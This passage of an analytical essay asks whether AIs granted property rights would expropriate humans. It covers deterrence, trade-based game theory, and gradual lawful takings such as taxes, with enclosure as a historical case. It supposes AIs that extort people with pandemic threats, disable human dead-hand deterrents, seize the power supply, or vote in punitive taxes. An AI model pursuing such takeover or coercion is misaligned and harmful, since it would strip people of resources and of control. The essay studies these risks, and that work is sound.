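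In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan argues that the risk would probably rise with time. Within a few em generations, ems would have a separate identity and separate friends, so the social ties Hanson relied on would weaken. Caplan also points out that humans in Hanson's scenario are hugely outnumbered and no longer produce anything, yet hold most of the wealth. That puts them close to the second illustration, where shared institutions protect least. He worries much less about AIs with robot-like minds, which he expects to leave humans in charge.

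### What humans could destroy

Humans might make expropriation unprofitable by damaging the AIs' property in response. In the first illustration, they would need to be able to destroy only 1 percent of what the AIs owned. Filan suggests that the more valuable the AIs' property is, the more easily humans could do expensive damage, unless AIs are also much better at security. Assadi observes that people kept early computers in locked rooms but now carry laptops around and sometimes drop them. An AI data centre is likely to be better guarded than a laptop, but it depends on power lines and cooling that are harder to protect.

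When humans own most of the wealth, they would have to destroy their own property to deter anyone. Salib and Goldstein compare this possibility in a footnote to Dead Hand, a Russian system that could reportedly launch nuclear weapons after an attack had killed the country's leaders. A similar system would automatically destroy resources that AIs wanted if AIs took over. In the second illustration, the AIs would gain nothing only if the system destroyed 540 of the 600 units and they lost another 60 in the fighting.

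Automating such a threat makes it more believable, since people who had already lost might see no point in carrying it out themselves. But an automated system could go off by accident, and AIs would have a reason to disable it before doing anything else. It would also be hard to set the system to respond to a small tax increase.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Assadi's employer, Mechanize, argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AIs with legal rights would have better options than violence. His example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it has roughly human abilities and can own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips, whereas theft might get it imprisoned or switched off. He cites Fearon, who argued in 1995 that wars between rational parties happen when bargaining fails, because fighting wastes things the two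 sides could have divided.

This argument's weakness is that a bargain can avoid a fight and still leave the weaker side with very little. Suppose that in the second illustration AIs were certain to win a fight that would waste 100 units. They would finish with 900, so they would reject any settlement that gave them less, and humans could keep at most 100 of their 600 units. A reader of Barnett's post objected that such settlements amount to extortion. An AI could demand money for not releasing a pandemic, and five minutes after people paid, it or another AI could demand far more.

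In Salib and Goldstein's mathematical model of the trade argument, a human and an AI can each either attack or trade. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A round of trade brings each side 3 and leaves both able to trade again, so after 1,667 rounds each has earned more than a successful attack would have brought. Courts can enforce each small trade, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because there might be no court left afterwards.

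They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. This isn't right, because discounted earnings can level off below 5,000 however many rounds there are. If each round counts for a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, trading forever is worth

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

which is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, the two would have to trade at least 58 times a year. AIs and humans could easily trade that often, but the result depends entirely on how large each gain is compared with the prize for attacking. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium in their final version of the game, since a player who expects an attack does better by attacking too. Trade makes peace possible, but each side must still trust the other to choose it.

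Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument depends on human labour being worth buying. AIs might trade just to get humans' land or minerals, but that reason for peace would last only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep people employable even if AIs are better at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because the half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work.

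AIs' incentive to take human property depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy were scarce, AIs that could do the same work as people with less of it would have no reason to hire them. Salib and Goldstein say these AIs would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Even if people stayed employable, their employers could value their work without wanting them to own anything. People who had lost their savings would still need wages, and might accept lower ones. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack ends all trade, an assumption that fits extermination much better than expropriation. If human labour became worthless, trade in labour could no longer protect owners, but precedent (Assadi's argument), shared institutions and the threat of damage still could, because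 none of them depends on anyone hiring humans.

### Takings that follow the law

AIs could also take human property without breaking any law. The table shows how much property humans would have left after 50 years of various small steps, ignoring any other gains or losses.

| What happens every year | What humans have left after 50 years | Which AIs would lose too |
|---|---|---|
| A 2% tax on wealth | 36% of their wealth | Those with savings |
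| A 5% tax on land, which humans pay by giving up land | 8% of their land | Those with idle land |
| Prices rise 5% faster than savings earn interest | 9% of the value of their savings | Those with cash or bonds |
| Companies give their AI managers new shares worth 3% of the existing ones | 23% of their stake | Outside shareholders |

In an online exchange about AI and property, one participant imagined 8 billion idle humans living among 8 trillion AIs that did all the work. The AIs could vote for taxes on land, or even on atoms, that no human could afford. He said his flat would hold several hundred server racks. Another participant answered that humans could own shares that grew faster than the tax, and that a group of AIs that voted for such taxes would have to worry that others would "play the same trick on them".

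The first participant wasn't persuaded. He thought young people leave the savings of the old alone because they care about their parents, expect to retire one day and would find it hard to organise to seize them. He thought only the difficulty of organising was likely to apply to AIs, and that they would soon overcome it.

Whether others could do the same depends on who owns the taxed property. A tax on all wealth would also hit obsolete AIs living on their savings, so AIs that expected to become obsolete would have a direct reason to oppose it. A tax on land might not worry them, because a mind on a computer needs very little space. If humans owned 1 percent of all wealth but half of the land, a land tax would take as much from them as from all the AIs together, although the AIs were 99 times as rich. Rich AIs could also vote to spend the revenue on subsidies for themselves.

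Humans can't rely much on the stopping point that Usher sees in ordinary redistribution, because idle humans have no effort to withdraw and a tax doesn't shrink the amount of land. AIs might even gain some output if the tax moved land to more productive users.

Small legal steps are also unlikely to frighten onlookers much. The taking in the earlier example multiplied the onlooker's fear by ten because it was unexpected. If she had thought a small tax increase 95 percent likely, seeing it would multiply her fear by only about 1.05. Each step also brings the takers less, so a small $p$ deters them more, but it still deters them little if it is close to zero.

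English enclosure shows that a lawful taking can be confined to one group. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,200 acts that turned shared fields and commons, covering about a fifth of England, into private holdings. Many villagers lost the right to graze animals or gather fuel, often with little or no compensation, and became more dependent on wages. Landowners dominated Parliament for most of this period, and their property stayed secure. Farm output probably rose.

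The rich can lose property gradually too. The top rate of Britain's estate duty, a tax on what people left when they died, rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 80 percent in 1949, and many landed families sold their estates. The tax applied to large fortunes of every kind, yet private investment continued.

AIs would need political power to pass such laws. *How to Count AIs* argues that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, so the main protection against losing control is political. That protection may weaken if governments no longer depend on human workers. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that labour-replacing AI would reduce society's incentives to care about people at all. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely tax foreign companies or non-voting immigrants so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because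 the country gains from their business. Idle humans without effective votes would lack this protection because they would have no business to offer.

Assadi argues mainly against total expropriation, which he thinks conquerors have seldom chosen. One of his examples is Yelü Chucai, an adviser who persuaded the Mongols to tax the people of northern China instead of killing them and turning their farms into pasture. But those farmers were worth sparing because they would go on producing grain and silk. He also describes Jefferson's plan for Native American land as a series of "semi-coerced" sales, and thinks it was economically rational, though not necessarily just.

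When Filan asks whether AIs might fight a war that took 10 percent of humans' property, Assadi says that something like this is much more likely if AIs have no property rights. Even if they do, he expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose what they own. He rightly regards this as very different from human extinction, but ten successive losses of 10 percent would leave humans with about 35 percent of their original property.
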